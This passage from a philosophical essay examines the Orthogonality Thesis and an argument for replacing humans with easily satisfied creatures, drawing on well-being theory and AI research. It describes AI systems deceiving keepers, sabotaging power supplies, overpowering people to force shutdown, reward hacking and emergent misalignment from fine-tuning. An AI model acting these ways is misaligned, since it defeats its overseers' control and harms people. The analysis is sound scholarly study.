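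The published title adds "Strong" before "Orthogonality Thesis". This matters because Bostrom claims only that the combinations of intelligence and goals could exist in principle. His claim is closer to the weak thesis, which Miller and colleagues don't dispute. Their cases concern whether a goal would last in competition with rivals. Anyone who set out to replace humanity with easily satisfied creatures would presumably keep them out of such competition.

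### Intelligence that develops together with values

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that separating intelligence from values would cripple any mind that had to deal with the real world. The two evolved together in animals. A bitter taste is both a warning that a berry may be poisonous and an urge to spit it out. Eyesight also picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores neutral background.

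An agent without such a filter would have far too much to consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves per turn over about 60 turns, which gives roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^2000 different 500-word answers. In ordinary life the possibilities have no limit. Researchers call this the frame problem, and Heylighen thinks values solve it by identifying what is relevant.

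He says that language models, the systems behind chatbots, avoid the problem because they absorb human values along with knowledge from human writing. If asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, a model would never suggest feeding people into the factory, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the Orthogonality Thesis does not apply to these systems.

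Chess also exposes a weakness in this argument. Programs such as AlphaZero play far better than people without examining 10^88 sequences, and their only objective is to win. They learn what is relevant to winning, and a paperclip maximiser could likewise learn to follow steel prices and ignore birdsong. Heylighen would reply that a board game is a closed world, whereas in the open world a machine trying to remove every obstacle to paperclip production would have to plan for an endless list of problems, such as hurricanes, rust and nesting birds. But a person with a single ambition doesn't plan for every obstacle either. She prepares for the likely ones and deals with the others as they come up, and it is hard to see why a machine would need human values to do the same.

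Heylighen's argument is more convincing as an account of how capable minds are likely to arise. If developers keep training these minds on human writing, most may acquire something like human values, however many other kinds of mind are possible. The frame problem doesn't arise for a creature that wants only one second of life, because it has no search to do.

### What training can show

Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that more intelligent AI will also be more moral, and contrast it with the Orthogonality Thesis. Experiments on trained systems can test parts of this dispute. A single system that combined great ability with a strange goal would prove that combination possible. Failing to find one would prove very little, because developers have built only a tiny fraction of the systems they could build. How often a goal appears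 also depends on the training method, so its frequency under one method may not hold under others.

Dung draws his evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Designers can choose almost any reward, as long as the system earns it often enough to learn from it. Some video-game programs have learned to score by going round in circles forever, and they do it very competently. Dung counts the reward as the system's final goal, in a thin sense of "goal" that only describes patterns of behaviour. He leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of complicated real-world tasks from just any reward. The game programs show that a system can combine a pointless goal with great skill at a narrow task, but such skill falls some way short of general intelligence.

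### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) took language models already trained to behave well and fine-tuned them (trained them a little further) on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports such answers at rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It did not arise when the code was secure, or when the same kind of flawed code came with an educational purpose.

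To find out why the lesson spreads, Nadaf studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller model. He gave it the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since only the instruction changed, any difference in the model's internal activity reflected how it represented the speaker. This difference was similar across four unrelated subjects and existed before any harmful fine-tuning.

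Nadaf then fine-tuned the model in a way that normally made 27.7% of its answers misaligned. When he removed the pattern from the model's activity throughout training, the figure fell to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. When he added the pattern to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. The fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a reckless character that the model could already represent. Removing the pattern during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior it was being taught.

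Nadaf did not reproduce the contrast between insecure and educational code in the model's answers. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. A measurement of the first training step did show a small difference in the expected direction. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from fine-tuning varies from question to question. A model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how well it would do on a question afterwards.

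These results count against Heylighen's confidence that a model trained on human writing will keep to human values. Human writing includes villains, and a fairly small amount of extra training can make a model act like one. The misaligned model in Nadaf's experiment still wrote fluently, averaging 85.9 out of 100 for coherence. But a model that gives a vicious answer a fifth of the time does not clearly have any final goal.

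The breadth of the change gives Heylighen's position some support. If values were as easy to separate in practice as the axes on Bostrom's graph, someone could train a model to write insecure code without changing its answers about dictators. In these models, dispositions seem to change together. That makes some combinations harder to produce by fine-tuning than others, though it doesn't show that any of them is impossible.

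### Whether preferences become more coherent with scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined the more basic question of whether language models have stable preferences at all. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 18 open-source and five proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and repeated each question with the order reversed.

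They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, the method gives each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which measures how much the utility fluctuates. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

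Larger models gave more decisive answers and contradicted themselves less. One kind of contradiction is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow, and they found some of the values disturbing, including cases in which models valued themselves above humans. On this evidence, greater ability makes preferences more coherent but doesn't guarantee that they are good, as a defender of the Orthogonality Thesis would expect.

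Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the preferences are so coherent. One can often fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, so they tested whether the preferences would extend to new cases. They wrote weaker and stronger versions of outcomes from the earlier study, making 100 "ladders" of seven steps each. A ladder about religious freedom, for example, might run from a ban on all worship to full legal protection. They had models choose between every step and 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should choose a higher step at least as often as a lower one.

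The study covered ten models in 16 configurations, some with step-by-step reasoning on and some with it off. On average, only 59.5% of the sequences never went down. When the models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time, so they were not confused about the ladders. Their preferences were least orderly on religion and personal freedom.

Size did not help in any regular way, as the three versions of GPT-5.4 show.

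| Share of sequences that never went down | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made more difference than model size, and the smallest version with reasoning beat the largest without it. But Ajayi and colleagues note that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models to imitate large ones, a practice called distillation.

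A model fails the test if it chooses one step 50% of the time and the next 48% of the time, even if all its other choices are in order. On a measure that tolerates small dips, the average fit to a steadily rising pattern was 0.93 out of 1. A model that picks the same side at every step also passes the test, because its rate never falls. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the flattest results and the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning on.

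Both studies can be right about what they measured, since choices that contain few cycles among 500 fixed outcomes may still go wrong when one of the outcomes is improved. Ajayi and colleagues report that in most comparisons the models chose the same side nearly every time, which suggests that many of the dips were real reversals. If a model prefers a modest improvement to some alternative, a larger improvement to the modest one, and the alternative to the larger improvement, no utility function can represent all three choices.

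## Which utility functions an agent can have, from impossible to trivial

According to P1, a creature can have any utility function, including ones that describe impossible goals and ones that describe goals requiring no effort. The replacement argument relies on goals that are very easy to satisfy, but some of the easiest hardly count as goals.

### Goals that nobody can achieve

Arbital's example of an impossible goal is to make the number of apples on a table even and odd at the same time. The goal contradicts itself, so nobody could achieve it, however much aliens offered to pay.

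An agent might still pursue an impossible goal. Armstrong imagines an intelligence that wants to disprove modus ponens within classical logic. Modus ponens is the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". He expects the intelligence to realise quickly that it has to prove classical logic inconsistent. Mathematicians have occasionally tried to do this, and it would give the intelligence plenty of work even if it never succeeded.

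Utility functions are a poor way to represent impossible goals. Suppose a function assigns 1 to every outcome in which the number of apples is both even and odd, and 0 to every other outcome. No possible outcome gets a 1, so an agent that understood this would have no reason to prefer one action to another and would behave like an agent that cared about nothing. An agent that had not noticed the contradiction might keep trying to achieve the goal, but only because it was wrong about what is possible.

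Other goals are consistent but hopeless. Arbital's example uses SHA512, a standard procedure that turns any data into a string of 512 zeros and ones. The goal is to make the string for a digital description of the whole universe come out as all zeros, as often as possible. A tiny change in the data gives a completely different string, and nobody knows how to work backwards from a string to data that would produce it. The best known method is to try at random, with about one chance in 10^154 of succeeding each time. Even the strong form of the Orthogonality Thesis allows that an agent could have this goal and be no better at achieving it than people working for pay.

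Some goals undermine the agent that has them. Bostrom's example is an intelligent mind that wants to be stupid. Armstrong adds an indirect case, in which an agent wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient. It is hard to see how an agent like that would have become intelligent. Arbital also excludes goals that specify the agent's own reasons, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips.

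The one-second creature's goal ends the creature's life, but it does not undermine itself in this way, because the creature can want the same thing for its whole life and get it.

### Goals that take little or no effort

A constant utility function assigns the same number to every outcome. All actions are then equally good to an agent with this function, so it might lie still or write a symphony, with no reason to prefer either.

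Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe two preferences that are almost as undemanding: that at least fourteen stars exist, and that somebody press a particular red button at least once. They suggest that designers could give such preferences to digital minds, which run on computers.

The preference about stars is nearly constant. If something were destroying the stars, an agent with this preference would try to save fourteen of them. But our galaxy alone has more than a hundred billion, so all the agent's options are equally good in any situation it is likely to face. The preference about the button gives an agent one thing to do, which takes only a moment.

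### Maximisers and satisficers

An agent with an easy goal may not stop once it has achieved that goal. A maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer accepts the first option it finds that is good enough, such as one with an expected utility of at least 0.95.

Suppose the agent with the red button gets a utility of 1 if somebody has pressed the button and 0 otherwise. It presses the button and is 99% sure that it pressed the right one. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 stops there. A maximiser presses again in case the first press missed, then checks the wiring and looks for other red buttons, because raising its certainty to 99.9% would raise its expected utility.

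Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this behaviour "entrenchment". They expect it from an agent that maximises expected utility, never rules out any possibility, and cares only about whether it has reached its goal. Their example is an AI that has to make at least a thousand paperclips. Even after making a million, it might be only 99.999% confident it had succeeded. It could always gain a little confidence by making more or checking again, and it might eventually compete with people for resources. If the goal were exactly a thousand paperclips, the AI would have a reason not to make extra ones, but it might count them forever. A deadline could help more, although an AI that was unsure of the time might still carry on.

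Satisficers can be dangerous too. If a satisficer's goal requires only a thousand paperclips, a plan to build a factory that makes a trillion is also good enough, and the satisficer may choose that plan if it finds it first.

P1 requires a creature that is completely satisfied by living for one second and then dying, so its utility function must have a maximum that it can reach. If a paperclip maximiser's utility is the number of paperclips, it has no maximum, because there could always be one more. A function could instead assign its maximum value, 1, to any total of a thousand or more paperclips, but a maximiser with that function might keep using resources after reaching that total. Someone who wanted to create as many satisfied creatures as possible would do better to create satisficers, or creatures that cease to exist once they have what they want.

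### The triviality problem

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the argument that very capable AI systems will act as expected utility maximisers because other agents could otherwise trade them into certain losses. For example, an agent might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It would then have an apple again but be three pence poorer. The agent seems to prefer bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots, and no utility function over the three foods can represent those preferences.

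Bales points out that a utility function can also depend on time. The agent may prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. Each trade then gives it something it prefers, and its preferences no longer form a circle.

One can do the same for any behaviour. An agent maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to doing exactly what it did and 0 to everything else, however foolish its behaviour was. Bales concludes that we can infer nothing about what an agent will do from knowing only that it will act as an expected utility maximiser.

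This makes P1 true too easily. A soap bubble that floats for a second and then bursts has maximised a function that assigns 1 to lasting one second, so it would count as a one-second creature if fitting a formula were enough for having a utility function.

The same standard would also make the replacement argument fail. A woman who practises for years to become a concert pianist and fails still maximises the function that assigns 1 to practising for exactly those years and failing. By this standard she is as well satisfied as the soap bubble, and nobody could gain anything by replacing her. The argument works only if some creatures are easier to satisfy than others, so it requires a definition of having a utility function that counts the pianist as disappointed.

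### What else having a goal could mean

Bales's remedy is to restrict which utility functions we may attribute to an agent, based on what we know about it. For example, one might argue that advanced AI systems will have fairly simple utility functions because these take less computing power. We also need to restrict which beliefs we may attribute to the agent. Otherwise, if a man walks into a wall, we could say that he was trying to leave the room and mistook the wall for a door.

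The soap bubble's utility function is very simple, so requiring simplicity does not exclude it. But the bubble fails Armstrong's informal test, which is whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. A gust of wind can burst it after half a second, while in still air it may last for ten. An agent that really aimed to last one second would get out of the wind and, in still air, find a way to burst.

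One could also look inside an agent to see which utility function it has. Armstrong distinguishes a utility function that programmers build into a machine from one that an observer writes down to summarise its preferences. A machine might use a built-in function every time it made a decision, which would fit Bostrom's requirement that a goal affect the agent's decisions. By this standard, a machine could really have the preference about fourteen stars even if nobody could tell from its behaviour.

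Shulman and Bostrom suggest treating preferences as things that, together with beliefs, help explain what an intelligent, goal-directed system does. This lets them attribute preferences to machines without deciding whether machines are conscious. It also excludes the bubble, since physics explains its behaviour and adding a desire to burst would not help. But the preference about fourteen stars doesn't explain anything a machine does in a universe with billions of them, and neither does a preference for at least thirteen. To tell the two apart, we would have to look inside the machine or work out what it would do if only thirteen stars were left.

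A constant function fails all of these tests except simplicity. It does not lead an agent towards any outcome, affect its decisions or explain its behaviour. So if having a utility function means having a goal, there is at least one utility function that an agent can't have. The one-second creature can pass the tests, as long as it would act to get its one second if it had to.

### The one-second creature as a decision-maker

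In Ghatanathoah's example, people make the creature and then kill it, so it doesn't have to do anything. If it had to arrange its own death instead, a second could be long enough, provided the creature ran on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions. At a million times human speed, one second would allow more than eleven days' worth of thought.

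More than one utility function fits the description "wants to live for one second and then die". If *L* is the creature's lifespan in seconds, two candidates are:

- Threshold function: *u*(*L*) = 1 if *L* is between 0.9 and 1.1, and 0 otherwise.
- Distance function: *u*(*L*) = −|*L* − 1|, which is minus the distance from one second.

If the creature has a reliable off switch, it can get the highest possible utility under either function by switching itself off after one second. Until then it will protect itself. If a technician reaches for the plug after half a second, for example, the creature has a reason to stop him. Bostrom notes that agents that place no final value on their own survival can still want to survive for the sake of other goals, and this is true of the creature for about a second.

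The two functions lead to different choices when death is harder to arrange. Suppose the creature has three switches and can use only one. The immediate switch kills it after a tenth of a second. Half the time, the precise switch kills it after exactly one second, but otherwise the switch jams and the creature lives for 101 seconds. The slow switch always works but takes three seconds.

| | Expected utility, threshold function | Expected utility, distance function |
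|---|---|---|
| Immediate switch | 0 | −0.9 |
| Precise switch | 0.5 | −50 |
| Slow switch | 0 | −2 |

With the threshold function, the creature uses the precise switch because no other switch gives it any chance of success. With the distance function, it kills itself immediately and gives up nine tenths of its second to avoid the risk of living much too long. It would use the precise switch only if the chance of a jam were below 0.9%.

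Suppose the creature is still alive after two seconds. Under the threshold function, every outcome is now worth 0. If the creature is certain of the time, it doesn't care whether it lives for another minute or another century. But if it sees any chance that its clock is running fast, it will still try to die at once, because nothing else could raise its expected utility.

With the distance function, the creature loses one unit of utility for each extra second it lives, so it always has a reason to die sooner. If it were locked in a box for a year with no way to die, it would lose about 31.5 million units. To avoid that, it might deceive its keepers, pick the lock or sabotage the power supply. Bales mentions an argument that AI systems are likely to seek resources and survival if they have goals without limits in time, space or quantity, such as winning as many games of chess as possible.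 The creature's goal concerns only its own lifespan, but it might still seek resources to help it die.

The distance function also has no lowest value, so if every option leaves some chance of living forever, every option has an expected utility of minus infinity and the creature cannot rank them. It fails Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition as well, because an extra year of life matters as much in the distant future as it does now. Capping the loss at, say, a billion units would solve both problems.

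### Death in the AIXI framework

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death for AIXI, the ideal agent that tries to collect as much reward as it can, as the point at which it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. AIXI's probabilities for its next percept can add up to less than 1, and Martin and his coauthors interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. For example, if it gives a red light a probability of 60% and a green light 30%, and no other percept is possible, it puts its chance of dying at 10%.

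A dead agent collects no rewards, so death is worth 0 by default. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. They then considered an ideal agent that already knows how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative and another option offers a positive reward, it will avoid certain death. If all its rewards are negative and it can kill itself, it will do so immediately.

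Suppose an agent can either die now or live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.4 at each. Living is worth 4 and dying is worth 0, so it chooses to live. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth 10 × (−0.6) = −6 and dying is still worth 0, so it chooses to die. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't normally affect an agent's choices, because all its options get worse by the same amount, but here the value of dying stays fixed.

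One can use this to build a one-second creature. Suppose each step lasts a tenth of a second, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each of the first ten steps and −1 for every step after that. If the agent always has a way to die that is sure to work, it will live for one second and then kill itself.

AIXI itself doesn't know its environment in advance, so its estimate of the risk of death changes with experience. Each time it survives a risky step, it becomes more inclined to think there was no risk, because only its death could show otherwise. Suppose the true risk is 10% per step, and AIXI compares this hypothesis with one that is identical except that there is no risk. The weight of the true hypothesis relative to the safe one falls by a tenth with every step AIXI survives, and after 44 steps that relative weight is below 1% of its starting value. AIXI may still believe that it would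 die if it did something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

### AI that seeks its own shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get useful work out of such a system, people would make shutdown difficult. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open it once the AI finished its tasks. If the AI learned to hack, it would use this skill to open the safe and switch itself off rather than use it against people. Goldstein and Robinson mention the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied as a possible way to give an AI this goal.

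They argue that entrenchment is less of a problem for such an AI. An AI that has made a thousand paperclips can keep checking them, but one that has shut down can't do anything more. An AI also can't mistakenly believe that it has ceased to exist, since it has to exist to believe anything.

The AI could still cause trouble before it shuts down. If it expected people to prevent a second attempt after a failed one, it might try to overpower them first. Goldstein and Robinson think that simply trying to shut down would usually be more reliable, because people could block a takeover. The AI might also misbehave to make people want to switch it off, for example by producing disturbing pictures of animals when asked for cute ones. Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding to misbehavior with a slow shutdown that leaves the AI running with too little computing power to do harm, so that it would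 do better by completing its work.

"Wants to be shut down" is as ambiguous as "wants to live for one second". An AI rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to care about the button itself, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button so it can keep pressing it. Another might want to be shut down as many times as possible, so it would want people to keep restarting it.

It is also hard to build an agent that does not care whether it is shut down. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved theorems suggesting that agents that meet some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to cause or prevent their shutdown button being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. Roughly, if an agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one, a small improvement to either can make the agent prefer it.

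### A simple goal in a simple mind

Ghatanathoah derives the one-second creature from the claim that an intelligence can have any utility function. That claim is too strong, because a constant function isn't a goal and some goals are too complex for any mind to store. But the replacement argument requires only a weaker P1, that a creature can have a goal completely satisfied by one second of life followed by death.

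The main disputes about the Orthogonality Thesis concern very intelligent agents. Someone could believe that every superintelligence would become kind and still accept that a much simpler creature could want to live for one second.

A short computer program could do everything the switch example requires. It would need a clock, a list of the switches with each one's chance of working, and a rule for comparing lifespans. It would choose different switches as the odds changed, and its built-in utility function would explain those choices. This makes P1 very hard to deny, but the program is a poor example for P2 because something that simple may not have a life that can go well or badly.

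## Whether getting what it wants makes a creature's life go well

According to P2, a creature that gets what its utility function ranks highest has a good life. Ghatanathoah's first footnote distinguishes decision utility from well-being, but Ghatanathoah doesn't keep to that distinction in the argument. He or she introduces the one-second creature as an intelligence with an unusual utility function, which is a claim about decision utility, and then counts its short life as a gain in well-being. The only reason given is that the creature got everything it wanted.

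### Why the two can come apart

An outcome can rank highest in a utility function without being good for anyone. A prisoner who has to choose between ten lashes and twenty will choose ten, but ten lashes are still bad for her. Similarly, a creature might want to die after one second because every moment of its life hurts. If it died then, it would get its highest-ranked outcome but would still have had a bad life.

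Nothing in a utility function marks the point above which a life is good. In the example with the three switches, a life of exactly one second had a utility of 1 under the threshold function and 0 under the distance function, and adding 5 to every number in either function wouldn't change the creature's choices.

People also want things that have nothing to do with their own lives. One reader of the post imagined a lifeless universe containing a printout of every possible chess game, and another universe with a few of the games missing. The reader didn't like chess but strongly preferred the complete set, even if nobody would ever see it and the reader would immediately forget having been asked. The complete set doesn't seem likely to do this person any good.

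A paperclip maximiser has only desires of this kind. Another reader asked how anyone could compare its well-being with a human's. Ghatanathoah suggested that its life is worth living if the world has more paperclips because of it. The reader objected that this treats the machine's decision utility as its well-being, and found it more natural to think the machine has no well-being, since it doesn't care about its own experiences. Ghatanathoah thought the reader was probably right.

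This concession defeats one of the post's three cases, in which paperclip maximisers gradually take over a human population's resources. If the maximisers have no well-being, a total utilitarian has no reason to give them anything. The concession doesn't affect the case with mice and lizards, because these animals can feel pleasure. The one-second creature is harder to classify, because its desire is about its own life but not about what that life feels like.

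Elsewhere in the discussion, Ghatanathoah rejects the idea that only experiences matter, arguing that someone whose partner cheats on her is worse off even if she never finds out and is just as happy as before. If so, the paperclip maximiser's indifference to its own experiences doesn't alone show that it has no well-being.

### The three main theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of what is ultimately good for someone into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. Parfit (1984) drew the same division in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*.

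Hedonists think that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasures outweigh its pains. If they are right, the one-second creature gains only as much as it enjoys its second, and its utility function doesn't show how much that is. A desire is fulfilled when the world turns out as the creature wants, and Heathwood points out in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that this doesn't require any feeling of fulfilment. Designers could make the creature feel delighted for a second. But if it then lived for a minute against its wishes and enjoyed the whole minute, a hedonist would have to say that its life had gone better.

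The form of hedonism that Parfit finds more plausible is closer to P2. He doubts that pleasures share a distinctive feeling, since quenching a thirst feels nothing like reading a tragedy. He thinks they are alike only in that people want them while having them. Some patients report that a drug left a sensation unchanged but that they no longer dislike it, and we would call that drug a painkiller.

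Parfit calls the resulting theory Preference-Hedonism. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric, and the theory implies that he was better off that way. If the one-second creature is conscious and wants the experience of being alive, then its second goes well under this theory. Its death doesn't make its life go any better, because it can't experience being dead.

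Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and an awareness of true beauty. The one-second creature has no time for most of these. A very fast digital mind could do more with a second, and Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could surpass humans on many objective lists. Such a mind could, for example, begin life with extensive moral knowledge and never do anything wrong. But its life would go well because of its knowledge and character, and giving it simpler desires wouldn't improve it.

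Only desire theories, which hold that someone's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, treat the one-second creature as a complete success. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call this view perhaps the most popular theory of well-being. But Mogensen (2024) notes in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* that almost nobody accepts it without qualification. P2 therefore depends on which desires count.

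### Desires about one's own life

Suppose a woman meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and she badly wants him to recover. He recovers years later, but she never hears about it. If fulfilling any of her desires makes her life go better, then his recovery does. Parfit finds this implausible and suggests counting only desires about one's own life, a view he calls the Success Theory.

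The Success Theory excludes the chess printouts and the preference that at least fourteen stars exist. It also excludes a paperclip maximiser's goal, if the machine only wants there to be many paperclips. The one-second creature's preference counts, because it is about how long the creature's own life lasts.

A small change to a goal can affect whether achieving it makes a creature's life go better. Parfit imagines being an exile who can't find out what has happened to his children. According to the Success Theory, his own life doesn't go worse if an avalanche kills one of them, but it does if their lives go badly because he brought them up badly, since he wanted to be a successful parent. A machine that wanted to be a successful maker of paperclips would be like the parent, and could have a good life by making a lot of them. A machine that only wanted the paperclips to exist wouldn't benefit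 in this way, though it might run the same factory.

Heathwood thinks the Success Theory excludes too much. Many people want their team to win as strongly as they want anything for themselves, and a victory seems to be good for them. A hedonist would count the pleasure they take in it, so Heathwood thinks a desire theorist should count the desire. If he is right, someone who wants to exclude the paperclip maximiser needs a reason other than the Success Theory.

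### Parfit's addict

Parfit's best-known objection to adding up satisfied desires involves an unusual drug. Someone injects a man with it, and from then on he wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, though it would become painful if he had to wait more than an hour. He never has to, because he has plenty of the drug. The injections aren't pleasant or painful either. He would mildly prefer not to be an addict.

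Suppose his desire for each dose has a strength of 50 and his wish not to be an addict counts for 5 a day. His total then rises by 50 − 5 = 45 every day, so a theory that adds up desires implies that the person who injected him did him a favour, which Parfit finds implausible.

Ignoring all desires that a person would rather not have would exclude too much. Someone in agony wants it to stop, and would rather not have that desire, because she would rather not be in agony. Ignoring her desire would imply that agony isn't bad for her. Parfit instead counts only what he calls global preferences, which are about a whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. The addict's global preference is not to be addicted, so the drug makes his life worse.

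Parfit supports this with a choice between fifty years of excellent life and an endless life that is barely worth living. If we add up satisfied desires, the endless life eventually has the higher total, because each dull day adds a little. He would prefer the fifty years, and he thinks they would be better for him.

Heathwood questions both examples. The addict strongly wants the injection, knows he is getting it, and still wants it while it happens. By Parfit's own account of pleasure, the injection would then be pleasant, and the addict would be like someone who craves coffee every morning and always gets it. This reply works only if wanting an experience while having it makes it pleasant. If the addict feels only an urge and finds nothing appealing about the injection, Parfit's verdict still seems right.

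In reply to the other example, Heathwood compares fifty excellent years with a hundred years that are each 95% as good. The hundred years seem better. If we double the length and reduce the quality by 5% again, the new life seems better still, and so does each life after it. But after ninety such steps, each year is only about 1% as good as one of the original years. Someone who prefers each longer life to the one before, but prefers the original fifty years to the last life, has circular preferences.

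The one-second creature does well whether we count all its desires or only its global preferences, which are desires about its life as a whole. Its only desire is of this kind, and that desire comes true. Parfit's proposal to count only global preferences does rule out another easy way to produce well-being, which is to give a creature thousands of trivial desires and satisfy them all.

### Strange, unreasonable and artificial desires

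A man knows he could make important discoveries in applied mathematics, but he would rather spend his life counting the blades of grass on various lawns. The Success Theory implies that counting grass could be the best life for him. Parfit took this example from John Rawls, who took it from a 1944 work by Stace. Parfit adds a nastier case, in which someone who knows the alternatives most wants to cause other people as much pain as he can without anyone finding out.

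A desire theorist might reply that real people who knew the facts would never want such things. Parfit thinks this reply is inadequate, because anyone who admits that the theory is wrong about an imaginary person has given it up. The reply is even weaker against the replacement argument, in which people would deliberately build creatures with bizarre desires.

Requiring desires to be well informed doesn't help much. The grass counter already knows what he is giving up, and if the Orthogonality Thesis is true, a creature could know everything relevant and still want only one second of life. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what he would want if he accurately foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of every option. He rejected this definition and added that the desires must be in harmony with reason. That requirement would probably exclude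 the creature, but only because some things are worth wanting and others aren't, which brings the theory close to an objective list.

Another possible limit is that a desire counts only if the person endorses it, for example by wanting to have it. This rules out the addict's desire, but Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could endorse their desires. A designer could make the one-second creature glad to want what it wants.

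They add that designers could instead build minds that want love, knowledge and achievement, as humans do, and satisfy these desires in virtual reality using few resources. So a limit strict enough to exclude the grass counter would still allow some creatures that are much easier to satisfy than we are.

It may also seem suspicious that somebody else chose the creature's desires. In a case from Heathwood, a billionaire offers to move a man permanently to a city he dislikes, with new friends and a new career that don't interest him. A pill will gradually make him want all of it, and more of his desires will be satisfied than in his present life. Heathwood would refuse, but he thinks the new life would be better for him, because we should judge each life by the desires he would have while living it. If a pill can give a man desires whose satisfaction benefits him, then presumably a designer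 can do the same for a new creature.

### A wish that comes true at death

The one-second creature's whole wish comes true only after the creature has stopped existing, so there seems to be no moment at which it benefits.

Parfit's exile suggests an answer. According to the Success Theory, it is bad for him if his children's lives go badly because of his mistakes, even though he will never know. If this happens only after he dies, his death only makes it certain that he will never find out, and his ignorance made no difference before. Parfit concludes that events after a person's death can make it true that he had a worse life. In the same way, the creature's death could make it true that its one second was part of a successful life, without benefiting a creature that no longer exists.

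Heathwood describes a stricter view from the philosopher Mark Overvold, who counted a desire only if what the person wants cannot be the case at a time when she does not exist. If the creature has separate desires to live for a second and to die afterwards, only the first counts, because the creature can be dead when it no longer exists but cannot be alive then. If it has one desire for the whole sequence, it may gain nothing.

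Designers could avoid the problem by giving the creature a different wish. A creature that wanted only to see a green light could get its wish while still alive, and wouldn't mind dying immediately afterwards. The replacement argument would work just as well with this creature.

In an extreme example of fulfilment after death, a commenter on the post imagines replacing humanity with an enormous number of paperclip satisficers. Each wants a few paperclips of its own kind and has no desire to expand. The satisficers then turn themselves into paperclips, leaving nobody alive. If each wanted to be a successful maker of its own paperclips, and if Parfit is right that what happens after death can affect how well a life went, then all their lives went perfectly.

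When someone asked, not very seriously, whether the satisficers would miss the joy of being maximisers, the commenter replied that satisficers are completely happy by definition. But a satisficer is defined by how it chooses, not how it feels, so the reply assumes P2.

### Desire without consciousness

A short computer program can choose among the three switches, and it presumably feels nothing, but it may still have desires. Mogensen considers it the mainstream view that desires don't require consciousness. On one influential account, a creature desires something when it is in a state that, together with its beliefs, makes it act in ways that tend to bring that thing about. The program is in such a state, so if it is always good for a creature to get what it desires, the program has a good life.

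The philosophers Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford accept that some beings without consciousness could have lives that go well or badly. But Mogensen remarks that "we do not feel sympathy for Samsung," even though companies also pursue aims and many people mean it literally when they say a company wants something.

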